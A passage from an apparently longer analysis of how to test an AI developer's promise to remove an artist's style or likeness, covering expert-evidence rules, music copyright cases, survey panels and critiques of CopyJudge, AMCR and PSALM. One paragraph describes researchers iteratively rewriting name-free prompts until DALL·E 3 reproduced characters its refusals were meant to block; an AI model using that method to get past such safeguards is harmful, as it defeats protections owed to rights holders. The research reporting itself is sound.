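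The strongest argument for this procedure is that a developer can use it without adopting the legal verdicts. A promise to remove the Ghibli style covers wedding pictures that copyright law probably doesn't prohibit, so a ruling on infringement couldn't settle whether the developer had kept the promise. But the parties can put any question they like to a panel, including whether a picture has the style of *Totoro*. When people disagree, as Sobel and Mengert did, the panel can at least show how many people take each side.

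### Who testifies, and about what

In music cases the expert is usually a musicologist, who transcribes both songs, lists what they share and searches earlier music for the same features. Art historians, illustrators and photographers can do the equivalent for pictures, for example by explaining which poses or kinds of lighting are standard in a genre. The search is often the most useful part, because if a shared feature appears in several older works, the defendant could have found it in any of them.

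Forensic voice examiners compare a recording of an unknown speaker with recordings of a known one, by ear and by measuring features such as pitch and vowel resonances. Many report a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the measurements would be if the same person spoke in both recordings than if different people did. Whether the speaker is the same person is the wrong question for a cloned voice. Lehrman never spoke the words that a clone of his voice produces, so a perfect examiner would conclude that he wasn't the speaker, even if his family thought he was. An examiner can explain which features the clone reproduces, but only people who know the voice can show whether it is recognisable. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 already lets such people identify a speaker in court without special training.

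Courts mostly limit copyright experts to the earlier part of a case and leave the final judgement to lay people, as in *Arnstein* and the Ninth Circuit's two-part test. One reason, given in *Arnstein*, is that popular songs are written for ordinary listeners. Another is that courts treat the final judgement as a question of fact, which the jury normally decides in a civil trial.

Courts make exceptions when ordinary people aren't the audience. The court in the *Altai* software case let experts help with the final comparison because few jurors can read code. In *Dawson v. Hinshaw Music* (1990), which concerned two arrangements of a spiritual, the Fourth Circuit told the trial judge to consider whether the real audience was the choir directors who buy sheet music. Balganesh, Manta and Wilkinson-Ryan note in *Judging Similarity* (2014) that the Fourth Circuit was the only federal appeals court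 to stress the intended audience explicitly. Its approach suits removal promises. A panel on Kelly McKernan's style should consist of people who buy or commission illustration, because most people have never seen McKernan's work.

Fromer and Lemley (2014) argue that a copy should infringe only if an expert finds it technically too close to the original and a consumer would accept it as a substitute. A promise written that way would be easier for the developer to keep, since an output would break it only by failing both tests. Alternatively, experts could define the style and lay people could decide which pictures have it.

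### What an expert has to show

Before an expert testifies in federal court, the judge has to approve the testimony under Federal Rule of Evidence 702. The expert needs relevant knowledge or experience, and the party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
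- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- the expert has applied those methods reliably to the case.

A 2023 amendment added the words "more likely than not" to the rule. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to these rules, many courts had been letting jurors weigh requirements that judges should have enforced.

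To decide whether an expert's method is reliable, judges start from five factors that the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court held that judges must also check the reliability of experts who rely mainly on experience, as many musicologists do, and let judges choose the factors that fit. The table applies the five factors to an expert on a removed style.

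| *Daubert* factor | What it would mean for an expert on a removed style |
|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | The expert lists the features that count before seeing any outputs |
| Peer review and publication | Other specialists have read and criticised the list |
| Known or potential error rate | The expert has sorted unlabelled originals, imitations and unrelated pictures, and someone has counted the mistakes |
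| Standards controlling its use | Written instructions fix the number of works to compare and the degree of resemblance required |
| General acceptance | Other people in the field compare pictures in this way |

Experts on art and music are weakest on the error rate. A musicologist's opinion usually rests on training and careful listening, and hardly anybody has tested how often musicologists are right by playing them pairs of songs with known histories. Judges generally admit musicologists' testimony anyway, but they have been less willing to admit testimony from voice examiners. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), a federal judge in Texas applied the *Daubert* factors and excluded an expert who had compared voices by listening to them and studying spectrograms, which are charts of the frequencies in a recording. A developer can easily test its experts better than the courts do, because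 it can generate as many test pictures as it likes and knows which model and prompt produced each one.

### When the witness is a program

Many developers would rather submit a program's output than an expert's opinion. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been considering machine-generated evidence for three years, and its examples include a machine-learning program that compares two works of art. If an expert relies on the program, Rule 702's reliability requirements apply, but if the evidence comes from an employee who only ran the program, it isn't clear that any rule requires the program to be reliable.

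In August 2025 the committee published a proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some thought it was too early for a rule, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Critics also worried that the rule would encourage parties to do without human experts. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that the current rules already allow this.

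On May 7, 2026, the committee settled on a revised draft limited to artificial intelligence. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, though other proof, such as convincing validation tests, might suffice in exceptional circumstances. It would also require the party to give notice. The committee then held the draft until technology experts could examine it at the autumn meeting. The committee's supervising body took no action in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

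Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes a different solution in an article abstracted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating in court what another person told them, and Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to what an AI system "told" them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules doubts that the existing rule applies, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies that the hearsay framework, with its many exceptions, is well suited to separating AI evidence that courts should admit from evidence they should exclude. For now, a studio employee might be able to testify that ChatGPT had identified a picture as Darth Vader, and the other side would have no clear rule on which to object.

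The parties to a removal promise don't have to follow the rules of evidence when they test a model, but they may need the results in court if a dispute arises. The committee's explanatory note to the revised draft is a good checklist for such tests. Among other things, a judge would consider whether the system's training data suit the case, whether anyone has validated it in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to it. A test that consists of asking GPT-4o to name the artist would have difficulty meeting most of these criteria, because the vendor can change or withdraw the model and outsiders don't know how many of McKernan's works were in its training data.

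### Two verdicts on borrowed music

Requiring a human expert does little to settle whether two works are similar if the other side can hire an expert who disagrees. In 2013 Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams asked a court to declare that their song "Blurred Lines" did not infringe Marvin Gaye's "Got To Give It Up", and Gaye's heirs counterclaimed. The heirs' musicologist, Judith Finell, found a "constellation" of eight similarities, including the main phrase, the hooks, the bass melodies and the percussion. Thicke and Williams's musicologist, Sandy Wilbur, disputed all eight and found no substantial similarity in melody, rhythm, harmony, structure or lyrics.

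According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Williams v. Gaye* (2018), the trial judge first narrowed the disagreement. He held that the heirs' copyright covered only the six pages of sheet music on file at the Copyright Office, so he struck out features that Wilbur said weren't on those pages, including the backup vocals and a four-note figure that Finell called "Theme X". He also removed features that nobody can own, such as the use of a cowbell, from the list of the heirs' second expert, Ingrid Monson of Harvard. The experts still disagreed about the hooks, bass lines, chords and vocal melodies, and he left those to a jury.

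At the trial, the jurors still heard about some of the musical elements the judge had excluded. Finell told them that Theme X and two others were in the sheet music after all, and Monson played "mash-ups" of the two songs to show that their melodies and harmonies fitted together. The jurors never heard Gaye's commercial recording, because the judge allowed only versions edited to match the sheet music. They found that Thicke and Williams had infringed, but rejected the heirs' claim about another of Thicke's songs. The trial court's final judgment gave the heirs about $5.3 million and half of the future songwriting and publishing income from "Blurred Lines".

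Two of the three appeal judges upheld the finding against Thicke and Williams without deciding which musicologist was right. They had to defer to the jury, and would have ordered a new trial for lack of evidence only if there had been no evidence of similarity at all. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen dissented. She considered the songs objectively different in melody, harmony and rhythm, and thought the majority had let the heirs copyright a musical style.

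Four years later, Judge Milan Smith, who wrote that majority opinion, reached the opposite result in his opinion for the Ninth Circuit in *Gray v. Hudson* (2022). The case concerned two short instrumental figures that repeat under the vocals. If the notes of the minor scale are numbered 1 to 7, the figure in Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" is 3-3-3-3-2-2-1-5. The one in "Joyful Noise", by the rapper Marcus Gray and others, is 3-3-3-3-2-2-2-1, followed by 3-3-3-3-2-2-2-6.

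Gray's musicologist, Todd Decker, listed five or six similarities, including length, rhythm, melodic shape and the quality of the sound, but conceded that none would have been enough by itself. Perry's expert, Lawrence Ferrara, pointed out that the six notes the two figures share also occur in "Jolly Old Saint Nicholas". Ou, in *Why AI-Generated Music Deserves the Same Copyright Rules as Everyone Else*, adds a Bach violin sonata and the theme from the 1954 film *Godzilla*. The jury sided with Gray and awarded $2.8 million, but the trial judge threw out the verdict and the appeals court agreed.

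The appeals court held that the similarities Decker had described were all common building blocks and weren't original even in combination, so it didn't have to choose between the musicologists. *Victory Is in Katy Perry's Veins*, by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, points out that Decker's own testimony had suggested this. The judge decides whether the law protects the similarities that an expert describes to jurors.

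The two cases also differed in procedure. Perry's side asked the judge to overrule the jury because the evidence was legally insufficient. In the Gaye case, neither side had made the motion needed for such a request before the jurors began to deliberate. Nobody can say whether the motion would have changed the outcome of the appeal, but it's uncomfortable that millions of dollars may have depended on it.

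A removal promise can avoid the problem by specifying which features count before anyone judges an output. Some courts now work in roughly this order. In a dispute over the singer Sam Smith's "Dancing with a Stranger", the judge addressed the extrinsic test in a separate first phase, according to the *Sound and Color v Sam Smith joint brief* (2026). An appeals court later held that a reasonable jury could find substantial similarity from the lyrics, rhythmic placement and melodic contour the plaintiff's experts had identified, according to Mondaq's *Sound and Color, LLC v. Samuel Smith*. It distinguished Gray's case because the musical figure in that case was so simple. Although the experts still disagreed after the first phase, the parties knew which features were in dispute before any jury heard the songs.

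### Surveys with a control group

For the lay panel, trademark surveys are a better model than juries. A trademark owner has to show that buyers are likely to be confused about who makes or endorses a product, and a survey can measure this directly. The standard format comes from *Union Carbide v. Ever-Ready* (1976). Union Carbide, which made Eveready batteries, objected to lamps sold under the name Ever-Ready. Interviewers showed people a lamp and asked who they thought made it, why, and what else the same company made. Hardly anyone named Union Carbide, but more than half named its products, such as batteries. The appeals court accepted this as evidence of confusion, because buyers can associate a product with a single source without knowing its name. Similarly, people may recognise an illustrator's work from book covers without knowing the illustrator's name.

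Some respondents will name the famous trademark owner whatever product they see. Researchers therefore show a second, randomly chosen group a control product, as similar as possible to the disputed one but without the disputed feature. If 30 per cent of the test group and 12 per cent of the control group name the trademark owner, net confusion is 18 per cent. Courts often treat a net figure of about 15 per cent or more as support for a finding of confusion, and one below 10 per cent as evidence against it. They give little weight to surveys with leading questions or the wrong respondents.

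A control group would have made the human test in *Concept Removal Guidance* much easier to interpret. After the removal, viewers still picked Van Gogh for 25.9 per cent of the pictures. Random guessing would give 20 per cent, but people don't guess evenly among famous names. If viewers would also have picked Van Gogh for 25 per cent of unrelated pictures, the method removed nearly everything they could recognise, but if they would have picked him for only 10 per cent, it left a good deal behind.

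A panel test also needs a suitable control. The test suggested for Franz Nicolay's songs used a genre description as the control because it was meant to measure only what his name added. A removal promise usually covers every prompt, including those that don't name the artist. If a model produces McKernan's style whenever someone asks for a dreamy watercolour portrait, control pictures made with that prompt will contain the style too, and comparing against them will hide the failure. Paintings by other artists in the same genre avoid this problem, but assessors may notice which pictures came from a machine. Pictures from another developer's model would be harder to spot, but that model may also have learned McKernan's style. The safest course is to use more than one kind of control and see whether the results differ.

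### What moves people's judgement

Subtracting a control group's answers corrects for guessing, but not for the influence of irrelevant facts. Before jurors decide whether two works are substantially similar, they hear how the defendant came to copy and how hard the plaintiff worked, even though they are supposed to compare only the works themselves.

Balganesh and colleagues tested whether people can judge similarity from the works alone. In their first experiment, 152 people recruited online rated the similarity of eight pairs of images on a scale from 1 to 7. The instructions told them to base their answers entirely on the works. Part of the experiment tested whether they did. One group read that the maker of the second image had copied the first, and the other group read that the maker hadn't known about it. The average rating was 4.61 in the first group and 4.28 in the second, a difference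 that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.009). The difference varied a lot between pairs. For one pair of rugs the averages were 4.20 and 3.51, while for a pair based on the painting *American Gothic* they were nearly the same.

In the second experiment, participants rated one pair of photographs on a scale from 1 to 10. All were told that the second photograph was a copy and that a finding of substantial similarity could make the copier liable. Among 352 participants, those who read that the original had taken about two months to set up gave an average rating of 7.21, and 28.7 per cent of them chose 9 or 10. Those who read that it had taken about ten minutes gave an average of 6.71, and 20.1 per cent chose 9 or 10. Another 141 participants read either that the copy had cut sales of the original by more than 60 per cent or that it had not affected sales, and this had no detectable effect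 on their ratings.

These shifts are small and would change the verdict only on borderline pictures, but those are the ones people argue about. The participants spent a few minutes on the task and rated similarity without deciding whether it was substantial. Jurors take longer and hear far more about both sides, which could weaken or strengthen the effect of a single fact. The first experiment matters most for a removal panel. Everyone involved in a removal promise knows or suspects that the model learned from the artist's work, and an organiser who mentions this puts the whole panel in the same position as the participants who heard about copying.

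People also have trouble judging one aspect of a work separately from the others. *Music Copyright Project* describes experiments with songs from real lawsuits. Listeners who heard two compositions played in the same key, tempo and style rated the compositions themselves as more similar than did listeners who heard them played differently. The judge in the Gaye case was therefore right to worry about the commercial recording. A style panel faces the reverse problem, since its members may find two pictures alike in style just because both show a woman with flowers in her hair.

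Knowing that a machine made a picture may also affect how assessors judge it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Behavioral research* provides the questionnaire from an experiment on how people judge the merit and substantial similarity of AI-generated works, and a developer could adapt it to check its own panel. Until it has done so, it is safer not to tell assessors which pictures are generated.

### Do assessors agree?

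Records of court decisions can show which issues decide cases, but not how often assessors agree, because each case normally gets one verdict. *An Empirical Study of Copyright's Substantial Similarity Test* found that plaintiffs do much better on the first question, whether the defendant copied, than on the second, and that winning the first makes little difference to the outcome. It also found that one of the main factors in which side won was how much the court discussed the limits of copyright. This fits the contrast between the Gaye and Perry cases and is another reason to write down in advance what an artist can't claim. But most disputes settle without a ruling, so the study can't provide an error rate for juries.

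Researchers who use people to judge generated images often report a single verdict for each one. In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025), who work for the insurer Munich Re, tested whether prompts can stop image models from copying 50 comic characters. They chose human evaluators because AI judges raise false alarms and distance scores miss obvious copies, and they made sure that every evaluator knew the characters in different poses. Their infringement rate is the share of characters whose picture infringes. Each picture counts as a yes or a no, so the rate doesn't show where evaluators disagreed. Some combinations of prompts brought the rate to zero for one of the three models, but with only 50 pictures, the true rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent.

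The examples in Sarna and colleagues' paper also show why assessors need written instructions. They count a Spider-Man as non-infringing because new clothes make him look very different, and a Mickey Mouse as non-infringing because his clothes and the shape of his face have changed, but they count a Pikachu in new clothes as infringing. These judgments may all be sensible, but evaluators who had read the 1977 decision about Mayor McCheese might have judged the images differently.

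To measure agreement, several people have to judge the same pictures independently. The percentage of matching answers is misleading when most pictures are innocent. Suppose two assessors judge 100 outputs. Both answer no for 88 and yes for 4, and they disagree about the other 8. They agree on 92 per cent, which sounds excellent, but of the 12 pictures that either of them flagged, they agree on only 4. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

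κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.92. Each assessor answered yes 8 times in 100, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.08 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. Kappa is then about 0.46, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, and it can be used with larger panels and missing answers. Researchers customarily treat an alpha of 0.8 or more as reliable and values down to about 0.67 as good enough for tentative conclusions.

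### A panel for Kelly McKernan's style

Suppose a developer has promised to remove McKernan's style and wants a test that both sides will accept. The numbers below are a starting point for negotiation, and the same steps would work for a character or a face.

1. **Define the style.** Each side's expert lists the features that make it up and those that any illustrator may use. A neutral third expert settles the differences. Nobody changes the list after the first test picture exists.
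2. **Recruit nine assessors.** They should buy, commission or teach illustration, and have no connection with either party. They spend some time with McKernan's paintings before the test.
3. **Prepare 250 pairs.** The left side shows four McKernan paintings. The right side shows one picture: 100 come from the edited model, 100 are controls with similar subjects, and 25 come from the original model with McKernan's name in the prompt. The last 25 repeat earlier pairs, to see whether assessors agree with themselves.
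4. **Hide the origins.** Assessors see the pairs in random order, without prompts or filenames, and hear nothing about copying, AI or the artist's working hours. The person running the session doesn't know the origins either.
5. **Give written instructions.** The question might be: "Taking the listed features together, does the picture on the right have the style of those on the left?" The instructions tell assessors to ignore the subject and the quality of the picture, and include a few worked examples.
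6. **Collect votes separately.** Assessors answer yes or no without discussion.
7. **Resolve split votes by a fixed rule.** Five votes out of nine make an output a failure. If the vote is five to four either way, eight more assessors judge the pair, and the majority of all seventeen decides.
8. **Report everything.** The report gives the failure rate for each kind of picture, the difference between the edited model and the controls, the number of split votes, and alpha.

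Two of these steps differ from what a jury does. Jurors deliberate, and in a federal civil trial they must normally be unanimous. Discussion would let one confident assessor sway the rest, which would make the agreement statistic meaningless, and a unanimity rule would let a single dissenter clear any output. A simple majority can also clear outputs wrongly. If 60 per cent of all suitable assessors would see McKernan's style in a picture, a random panel of nine will still clear it about 27 per cent of the time. A panel of seventeen will clear it about 20 per cent of the time, which is why close votes go to more people.

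The parties can use the original model's pictures to test whether the panel recognizes McKernan's style. If the assessors don't see it in most of them, a low failure rate for the edited model isn't evidence that the style was removed, and the parties should find other assessors or choose prompts that bring the style out more clearly. They should also calculate alpha for the edited model's outputs alone, since the easy cases will raise the overall figure. If alpha for those outputs falls below the agreed level, the definition of the style is probably too vague. The contract should then require a new definition and a second test, because otherwise the developer would benefit from the assessors' disagreement.

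Suppose the panel finds McKernan's style in 12 of the 100 outputs and 5 of the 100 controls. The net rate is 7 per cent, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, which is too wide to show whether the developer has met a limit of 10 per cent. Four such batches, with new pictures and new assessors each time, would cut the margin to about 4 points. At fifteen seconds a pair, each of the 36 assessors would need a little over an hour, plus time for close votes.

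## The case for software that applies the legal test

Only software can check outputs as fast as models produce them. The panel proposed for Kelly McKernan's style needs 36 people, each working for more than an hour, to judge 400 pictures. That is enough to estimate a failure rate, but not to catch failures in later pictures. If an image service produces a million pictures a day and one in a thousand contains a style or likeness it promised to remove, it will release a thousand failures a day unless it checks every picture. Having nine assessors each spend fifteen seconds on every picture would take 37,500 hours of work a day.

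Software also makes it practical to repeat a test. Developers update their models often, and any update might bring a removed style back. A program can rerun last month's test overnight with the same instructions. How the developer came to copy also can't affect the result if that information is left out of the program's input.

Scharrenberg and Sun (2025) write in *Copyright Infringement by Large Language Models in the EU* that courts settle disputes one at a time and after the fact, while developers have to control billions of files and outputs in advance. Developers do this with numbers such as word overlap and cosine similarity, which measure something different from what a court assesses. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that lawyers and engineers should design the measurements together. Several research groups have tried to build measurements that follow the law more closely.

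### How CopyJudge reaches a verdict

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, turned the three steps of the *Altai* software case into instructions for vision-language models, which are AI models that accept pictures as well as text. Their program compares one generated image with one copyrighted image. It presumes that the developer had access to the original and asks only whether the two are substantially similar. GPT-4o plays every role:

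1. **Abstraction.** One model describes both pictures in words, covering composition, themes, colours, textures and anything visually unusual.
2. **Filtration.** A second model strikes out generic concepts, common patterns, functional features and material from the public domain, then lists what remains of each picture.
3. **Scoring.** Three models look at both pictures, the two lists, and some example pairs that people have already rated. Each gives a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence from 0 to 1, and a reason.
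4. **Debate.** Each of the three reads the others' scores and reasons and may change its own. They stop when all three scores lie close enough together, or after five rounds.
5. **Verdict.** A final model combines the scores and reasons into one score, and the program reports infringement if that score exceeds a threshold.

One of the printed examples compares a copyrighted picture of a green superhero in torn trousers with a generated picture of a green fantasy warrior. The program treated green skin and large muscles as a common trope, found that the clothes, accessories and style differed, and gave a score of 0.37, which counted as no infringement. A lawyer would probably reason similarly.

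The filtration step is weaker than a court's, though, because GPT-4o relies on what it learned in training and doesn't search earlier works as an expert would. The three scoring models also receive the complete pictures. The filter identifies what they should disregard but doesn't remove it from the pictures, so overall resemblance may still affect their scores, as it affects jurors' judgments.

### What the accuracy figures mean

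Liu and colleagues tested CopyJudge on three sets of images. The largest, D-Rep, has 4,000 test pairs of real and generated images that people rated from 0 to 5 for similarity. The researchers counted a rating of 4 or more as infringement. One of the other sets covers ten cartoon characters, such as Mickey Mouse, and the other covers ten famous artworks. For each character or artwork, they generated pictures with three models and picked by hand one infringing and one non-infringing picture per model, for 60 pictures in each set.

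The table gives accuracy, the share of correct answers, followed by F1, both in per cent and rounded to one decimal place. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of infringing pairs that the program finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last two rows, which are not from the paper, show what a program would score if it ignored the pictures and always gave the same answer.

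| Method | D-Rep | Cartoons | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 27.4 / 42.3 | 51.7 / 67.4 | 50.0 / 66.7 |
| LPIPS | 26.9 / 42.3 | 56.7 / 68.3 | 66.7 / 67.7 |
| SSCD, trained to recognise edited copies | 43.7 / 44.4 | 58.3 / 70.6 | 90.0 / 90.3 |
| PDF-Emb, trained on 36,000 D-Rep samples | 79.9 / 57.1 | 61.7 / 71.6 | 81.7 / 80.7 |
| CopyJudge | 75.7 / 51.0 | 91.7 / 90.9 | 93.3 / 92.9 |
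| Always "yes" | about 27 / 42 | 50 / 67 | 50 / 67 |
| Always "no" | about 73 / 0 | 50 / 0 | 50 / 0 |

CopyJudge's accuracy of 75.67 per cent on D-Rep is only about three points higher than that of a program that always answers "no". If a share p of the pairs are infringing, a program that always answers "yes" has an accuracy of p and an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). The results for pixel distance and LPIPS fit this formula almost exactly when p is about 0.27, so about 27 per cent of the pairs must be infringing. A program that always answered "no" would therefore be right about 73 per cent of the time.

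CopyJudge's F1 of 51.04 reflects both missed pairs and false alarms. By a rough calculation from the published figures, it finds about 47 per cent of the pairs that people rated 4 or more, and about 45 per cent of the pairs it flags are false alarms. False alarms matter less if people check them afterwards. But if a developer used the program to decide which pictures a panel sees, the panel would never see about half of the failures.

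The simple methods do so badly on accuracy because Liu and colleagues chose each method's threshold to maximise F1. When a score is only weakly related to the labels, the best way to raise F1 is to label nearly everything as infringing. With thresholds chosen for accuracy, the same methods would have reached at least 73 per cent by labelling nothing as infringing. Liu and colleagues also don't mention using separate data to choose the thresholds. If they chose and tested them on the same images, every figure in the table is somewhat inflated, including CopyJudge's. A developer who has promised to remove a style or likeness must set the threshold before seeing the outputs.

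The cartoon result is better evidence for CopyJudge than the artwork result. CopyJudge got 55 of 60 cartoon pictures right, and the next best method got 37. It is hard to recognise Mickey Mouse in a new pose and setting from distance scores, but a promise about a character depends on doing so. On the artworks, CopyJudge got 56 right and SSCD got 54. With only 60 pictures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for CopyJudge's cartoon accuracy runs from about 82 to 96 per cent. The researchers also selected the pictures themselves, so the sets may contain few borderline cases, which are the ones people would argue about.

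None of the labels comes from a court. The people who rated D-Rep judged similarity, not the copying of protected expression, so an answer that is wrong by their ratings may be right in law. In one failure that Liu and colleagues print, people rated two pictures of the same person 5, but CopyJudge gave them 2 because the style, composition and context differed. The judges who compared the two photographs of Michael Jordan might well have agreed with CopyJudge. In another failure, it gave two colourful streets a 4 where people had given a 1, even though its written reason was that a common scene made infringement less likely. A developer therefore can't assume that the reason explains the score.

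Most of the ten artworks, including the *Mona Lisa* and *The Starry Night*, are also out of copyright. The filtration instructions tell the model to remove public-domain material, so a program that followed them strictly would have nothing in the *Mona Lisa* left to compare. The 93 per cent result shows that CopyJudge can recognise a famous picture, but not that it applies copyright law.

A separate test on 200 D-Rep pairs measured how much parts of the design help. GPT-4o alone, asked for a score, had an accuracy of 73.7 per cent and an F1 of 42.4. Adding abstraction and filtration raised these to 76.5 and 44.8. Adding human-rated examples instead raised them to 76.5 and 48.4, and the full program reached 78.5 and 51.7. On these labels, the examples helped at least as much as the legal steps. The parties to a promise about McKernan's style could therefore have a human panel judge some pictures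 first and give the program those verdicts as examples.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably read the pictures better. A better model wouldn't turn similarity ratings into legal rulings, however.

### Speed, and a program that grades itself

CopyJudge takes 88.7 seconds per pair on average, and the comparison and debate account for 75.6 of them. That is slower than a human assessor. A developer can run many copies of the program at once, but few users would wait a minute and a half for each picture to be checked. The number of comparisons also grows with the reference set. Checking 1,000 outputs against 100 paintings means 100,000 pairs, or nearly 2,500 hours of processing. A faster program could first pick out the few paintings closest to each output, but any match it missed would never reach CopyJudge.

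Liu and colleagues also use CopyJudge's verdicts to prevent copying. Another model uses the reasons CopyJudge gives to rewrite the user's prompt until the similarity score is low enough. On 200 images that a model had memorised, this cut the average score from 0.869 to 0.468, while an older method reached 0.605. But CopyJudge supplied both the feedback and the final scores, so the method would look just as successful if the rewriting model had only learned to produce copying that CopyJudge fails to detect. A developer who uses a program to tune a service therefore needs a different assessor to test whether the service performs as promised.

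The researchers also used the same method in reverse to test commercial generators that refuse requests containing famous names. They had a model start from a description without the name and intensify it until DALL·E 3 drew something close to the character or artwork. This is an easy way to find requests that bring back the removed content without naming it.

### Copying in one corner of a picture

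CopyJudge gives a single score for the whole picture. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *AMCR* that whole-image scores can miss a small copied part, such as a logo on a shirt, because the rest of the picture dilutes it. Their program uses the image generator's attention maps, which show how strongly each region of the picture responds to each word of the prompt. The program gives the most responsive regions extra weight, turns them into a CLIP vector, and compares that vector with each patch of the copyrighted image. The closest patches count most, so one good match can raise the score.

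The idea is sensible, but the results don't yet support it well. AMCR's accuracy on D-Rep is 73.5 per cent, and the baselines in the paper imply that always answering "no" would score about 71 or 72. Yin and colleagues describe only ratings above 4 as infringing, while CopyJudge also counts ratings of exactly 4, so the two programs can't be ranked from these figures. Some of the published numbers for a second dataset, LAION-5B, are impossible. The table gives pixel distance an accuracy of 30.7 per cent and an F1 of 57.3 per cent, but F1 cannot exceed 47 per cent at that accuracy.

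AMCR has no filtration step, so a matching patch raises the score whether it shows a cartoon character's face or a brick wall. Its other component, which rewrites risky prompts, also goes further than copyright requires. In the paper's example, it changes a request for a cheerful plumber in a red cap and blue overalls, which might produce Nintendo's Mario, into a request for a smiling technician in neutral colours. Many real plumbers wear blue overalls, so a developer who promised to remove Mario and used this tool should also measure over-removal.

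### PSALM and the retelling of a story

Written works allow a finer breakdown than pictures because literary scholars already have terms for the parts of a story. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, used these terms to build PSALM, a program that compares two passages under European copyright law. Six of its ten evaluators measure similarity in writing style, narrative voice, characters, plot, sequence of scenes, and world-building (the geography, rules and customs of the fictional world). The other four check for features that might make a similarity lawful, namely parody, pastiche, quotation, and *scènes à faire*, the stock elements of a genre.

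Each evaluator prompts a language model, GPT-5-nano, with several narrower questions and then has it weigh the answers. For narrative voice, the questions include who tells the story, how close the narrator stays to the characters' thoughts, and whether the narrator addresses the reader. The first two together count for about 45 per cent and the last for about 5 per cent. The model then picks one of five verdicts, from "clearly different" (0) to "identical or near-identical" (1).

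To imitate a removal, Scharrenberg and Sun translated passages by eleven Dutch authors from before 1900 into modern Dutch and English, and trained a small Llama 3.2 model in each language to produce them on request. They then applied an unlearning method called negative preference optimisation to about 130 of the roughly 500 passages. This method trains the model to make those passages less likely and penalises changes in its behaviour on the rest. The table shows average scores for the passages the models were supposed to forget.

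| Measure | Before training (English / Dutch) | After training (English / Dutch) | After unlearning (both languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.05 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.97 | Exact matches 0; partial overlap about 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Style and voice | 0.18 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.97 | About 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Characters, plot, scenes and world | 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.95 | About 0.15 to 0.35 |

The unlearning succeeded completely by the usual test, which looks for exact copies. But PSALM still rated some of the new outputs as very similar or nearly identical to the originals, especially in their characters and world-building. Scharrenberg and Sun conclude that a model can stop reproducing a story's wording and still generate much the same story. If that is right, exact matching as a success criterion gives novelists very little protection.

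The averages are weaker evidence for this than the individual cases. In English, the range of content scores after unlearning includes 0.21, the score of the untouched model, which had never trained on the passages. The untouched model also received general scenarios, while the unlearned models received their training questions, which mention characters, settings or events from the source. Any model that follows such a question will produce some of the same characters and places. Giving the untouched model the same questions would show how much of the remaining similarity comes from the prompt. The text also reports statistical tests against the untouched model, but the supporting table compares the unlearned models with the trained ones, on passages the unlearned models were supposed to keep.

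To validate PSALM, Scharrenberg and Sun wrote a test pair for each of the five verdicts each evaluator can give, and ran every pair five times. About 95 per cent of the scores fell within 0.1 of the intended score. They say this shows only that GPT-5-nano applies their instructions consistently, not that a copyright lawyer or a court would agree with the scores. The evaluators for characters and pastiche were the least stable, and they consider PSALM better at detecting very high or very low similarity than at judging borderline cases. They chose the weights by judgement. Nobody has tested the program on texts written to fool it.

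They also caution that a high score on one element can make up for a missing one in a weighted total, whereas in law a missing element can defeat the whole claim. PSALM's legal basis also needs updating. Its introduction lists overall impression among the factors courts weigh, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected that test for copyright in its furniture judgment of December 2025.

A removal promise can avoid much of this trouble by using the evaluators separately. For example, an author and a developer could agree that no more than 2 per cent of outputs may score 0.8 or higher for narrative voice, whether or not copyright protects it. They would still have to check the scores against the judgments of readers who know the author's work.

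### Using a generator to find out what is generic

These programs need the most help with filtration, because they rely on GPT-4o's guesses about which elements are common. In *Copyright Regenerated*, Hacohen and Elkin-Koren (2024) propose using a generative model to measure how common they are. During training, a model learns which combinations of elements occur often and becomes more likely to use them in new works. They would therefore give a combination a higher originality score the less often the model uses it. A court could then give broader protection to works with higher scores.

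For the painting of a heron at dusk, such a measurement might show that image models often add reeds around a heron when the prompt doesn't mention them, but hardly ever curve its neck against the horizon as this painter did. The list of protected elements would then be based on millions of pictures, not just one expert's memory.

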